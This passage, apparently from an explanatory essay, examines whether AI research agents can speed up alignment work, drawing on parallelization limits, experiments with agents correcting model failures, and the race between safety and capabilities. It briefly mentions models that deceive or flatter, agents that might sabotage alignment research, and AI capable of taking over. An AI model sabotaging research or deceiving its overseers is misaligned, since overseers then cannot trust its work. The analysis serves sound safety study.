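| Slower than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
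| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster, but it doesn't accelerate indefinitely |

He gives two reasons why AI research isn't perfectly parallelizable. One is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some steps must happen in order. Extra chips allow more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each one. Running every possible experiment at once is impossible. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, storing all the possible versions of the model would take a structure far too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

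The other reason is coordination, because a million AI researchers have to make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. New copies can start with the same knowledge as the old ones and don't need years of education, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number that can usefully work together. But copies with identical knowledge also tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make AI researchers much more varied than people, although they are much less varied today.

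Soares claims that fields advance when a new generation replaces slightly wrong concepts. AI could speed this up, because a new model takes months to train, while a human generation might need eight years or so. But if the new model learns from the same papers as the old one, it may only inherit the old concepts faster.

Nobody yet knows which of the three cases applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The experiment would show at what group size extra agents start to duplicate one another's work, and how much improved coordination tools raise that number. The time is fixed because researchers might otherwise mistake the growing difficulty of the problem for a limit on parallel work.

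His underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. Different people could have found these improvements at the same time if each works independently of the others, but researchers probably had to find them in order if they work only in combination. As with the gaps between primes, the dates of discovery alone wouldn't show which was the case.

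*AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports a similar, small experiment. It compares four AI agents working independently, four that share their experience, and four that share it and also have specialized roles. Four agents are far too few to find a ceiling that might be in the thousands. The tasks also mainly concern making AI more capable, and the ceiling for alignment research could be higher or lower.

### AI researchers on ten known failures

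The most encouraging evidence comes from experiments that Anthropic described in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Each team of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to correct one failure in a small language model. The ten failures included deception, flattery, inventing facts and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received scores on three to five tests and tried again. The agents could read one another's results. A separate test, hidden from the agents, checked whether the improvement was real.

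The best methods improved the hidden test score for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing each up to eight hours. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

This comparison favours the agents in two ways. They could test and revise their methods, while the people had to submit their ideas untested. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150, so some of it was probably luck. But even a fairer contest would leave a large difference in cost, since an agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

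In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version it produced scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. If this kept working, each generation of AI could help align the next, which is what people who see alignment as an incremental craft hope for.

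The experiments also give some evidence that coordination helps. Agents working to reduce flattery achieved 23.3 percent of the possible improvement when they could read one another's results and 17.1 percent when they couldn't. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the true effect could be quite different. The agents also showed the lack of variety that worries Trammell, since 98 percent of their methods used the same basic technique. This did no obvious harm, as teams that explored more widely didn't score better, but it could on a problem where the popular technique doesn't work.

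These experiments were fast because each test was short. An agent that needs 30 rounds of half-hour training spends only 15 hours waiting. If a failure appeared only during long tasks and each test took three days, the same 30 rounds would take three months, however fast the agent thought. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to require such tests, and warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. Better predictions of which experiments will succeed could reduce the number of rounds.

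### AI researchers on open questions

Another experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no score to improve. One question concerned the personalities that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run its AI model, and money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

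The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers were still clearly rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas similar to the human authors' first ideas, but abandoned the ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and badly designed tests. One had planned to explore three methods over 36 to 48 hours but settled on the first after five hours. When automated reviewers criticized the design of the research, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again.

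Running the agents faster might not have helped, because they stopped with time remaining and more than half of their AI budget unspent. Running more copies might have helped if some had chosen better directions, but someone would still have had to recognise the best paper. The automated reviewers in the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance, which could mean that they correctly judged the papers to be bad or that they would have rejected any paper.

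Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw almost all the same failures. Both models are several months old. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested newer ones, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of employees. But newer agents are better at engineering. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 matched or beat human-built systems on all six AI engineering tasks, while the other ten agents did much worse on average.

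In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI research agent to a robot that can pick only the low apples. The robot saves a lot of work at first, but people still have to climb for the rest. If picking the high apples is on the critical path, the harvest may finish hardly any sooner.

Tadepalli gives a formula for how much help such a partial robot can be. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks, people have to do the rest, and there is unlimited computing power. The most research that L people can then produce is equivalent to the unaided work of

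L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

people, where σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and σ is zero, 100 people can do the work of 1,000 at most. If σ is 0.5, they can do the work of 10,000. Running more copies of the AI brings the field closer to this limit, but only a more capable AI raises it. The formula also treats the human tasks as divisible. If one of them takes a single person 15 years, the project takes at least 15 years whatever the formula gives for the total.

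### Whether anyone has tested the serial part

None of these experiments tests whether AI can do the conceptual work Soares had in mind. Chen and colleagues began with failures that people had already named and learned to measure. Kirgis and colleagues came closer, because their agents had to decide what would count as an answer, but human researchers had answered the same questions within months. Neither experiment required replacing the basic concepts of a field.

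Language models have solved open problems in mathematics, but that doesn't settle whether AI researchers will remove the limit either, because those problems had already been stated precisely. Soares thought that alignment researchers didn't yet know how to state their problems precisely.

A more direct test might be to train a model only on what physicists had written before 1905 and see whether it could work out special relativity. Even a success would be hard to interpret, because the people running the test would already know the answer and could stop when the model reached it. Researchers who don't know the answer have to decide whether a strange new theory is a breakthrough or a mistake.

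That difficulty is central to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which examines plans for AI agents and people to work together on aligning each successive generation. It lists three ways such a plan could fail: the agents might sabotage the research, nobody might find a solution, or the agents might produce convincing research with a serious error that neither they nor the people notice. The paper focuses on the third, which it describes as a danger even if the agents are trying to help, because alignment includes many vague tasks whose answers are hard to check.

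Undetected errors are especially dangerous when there is a deadline, because a field that wrongly thinks it has succeeded may approve building the dangerous system when it should ask for more time. Careful checking reduces this risk but can become a serial step. In the example with 25 years of alignment work, AI researchers took 7 years and capable AI arrived in year 11. If people spend three months checking each year's worth of results before the next can begin, checking adds 6.25 years and alignment finishes more than two years late.

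### The race between automated safety and automated capabilities

In 2024 Cotton-Barratt considered how much effort safety would need, compared with capabilities, at each stage of AI development. He expected early AI with broadly human abilities to need relatively little, because it would have few ways to threaten humanity's survival. Strongly superintelligent AI might also need little, because by then researchers would understand how to build it safely. He thought the risk was probably highest in between, when AI was mildly or moderately superintelligent.

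This middle period is also when automated capabilities research is most likely to leave automated safety research far behind, because AI may be superhuman in some fields and still poor in others. Before this period, AI improves at roughly human speed in every field, so no field can get far ahead. After it, AI can do every kind of research well, and the balance depends mainly on how people choose to divide their computing power.

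That reasoning alone doesn't favour either side, since safety research could get ahead instead. Suppose, with toy numbers, that alignment needs two more years at human speed and capable AI needs three. If AI speeds up alignment twofold and capabilities fivefold, alignment takes 1 year and capable AI takes 0.6 years. If the speedups are reversed, alignment takes 0.4 years and capable AI takes 1.5 years.

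Cotton-Barratt had two reasons to expect the first result. First, good measures may be easier to design for capabilities than for safety, and AI improves most easily at tasks it can score. Second, safety researchers may need philosophical skill to recognise which directions are safer, while capabilities research can do without that skill. Chen and colleagues have since shown that some alignment problems have usable scores, so the first reason is weaker for those problems. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study support the first reason in the case of open-ended research, although capabilities research also includes open-ended questions.

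He expected both disadvantages to shrink as AI approached strong superintelligence. A system that understood a subject deeply could use its own judgment instead of a simple score, and would probably be better at philosophy too. One reader gave only a 30 or 40 percent chance that superintelligence would be competent at philosophy without a special effort by its developers. Cotton-Barratt concluded that people should speed up the uses of AI that help with safety and coordination, and prepare before the middle period for the cooperation it may require.

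The race also depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, examines when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power. Better AI has to speed up research, and that research has to produce better algorithms, which improve AI further. Progress keeps accelerating only if each round of this loop has a strong enough effect on the next.

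By the paper's rough calculation, the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The estimate from engineers' reports was about 9 percent, which was too low, but the figure appeared to be rising. METR later found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. This suggests that the loop has become stronger, but doesn't prove that it can sustain itself, because Anthropic was also adding computing power.

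An acceleration might also be temporary or narrow. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half of its compute. If AI cuts the compute for one part to almost nothing but can't improve the other, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient, and progress slows again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also considers AI that becomes much better at improving algorithms but not at tasks whose results are harder to check. If dangerous AI requires those broader abilities, a narrow acceleration might not bring the deadline much closer. But it might not help with conceptual alignment work either, because the results of that work are also hard to check.

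The opposing hope is that AI will do most alignment research shortly before the deadline, so that earlier human work hardly matters. It is quite plausible that AI will do most of the research by volume. Suppose 100,000 AI researchers who think ten times as fast as people work on alignment for one year. They do a million person-years of work, but even if no step involves waiting, each chain of research advances by only ten serial years. That is enough if people have already completed 15 of the 25 serial years needed, but not if they have completed 5. Researchers who think 50 times as fast as people could finish the whole chain in six months, again if no step involves waiting.

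Whether AI researchers can remove the limit depends much more on their speed and judgment than on their number. They also have to be trustworthy enough to use, and good enough at conceptual work, before AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe. If the first AI that can do the hardest alignment research is also the first that can take over, people would have to rely on it before they knew how to align it. If the research ability comes a year or two before the ability to take over, the AI researchers have time to help, especially if people use them for alignment first.
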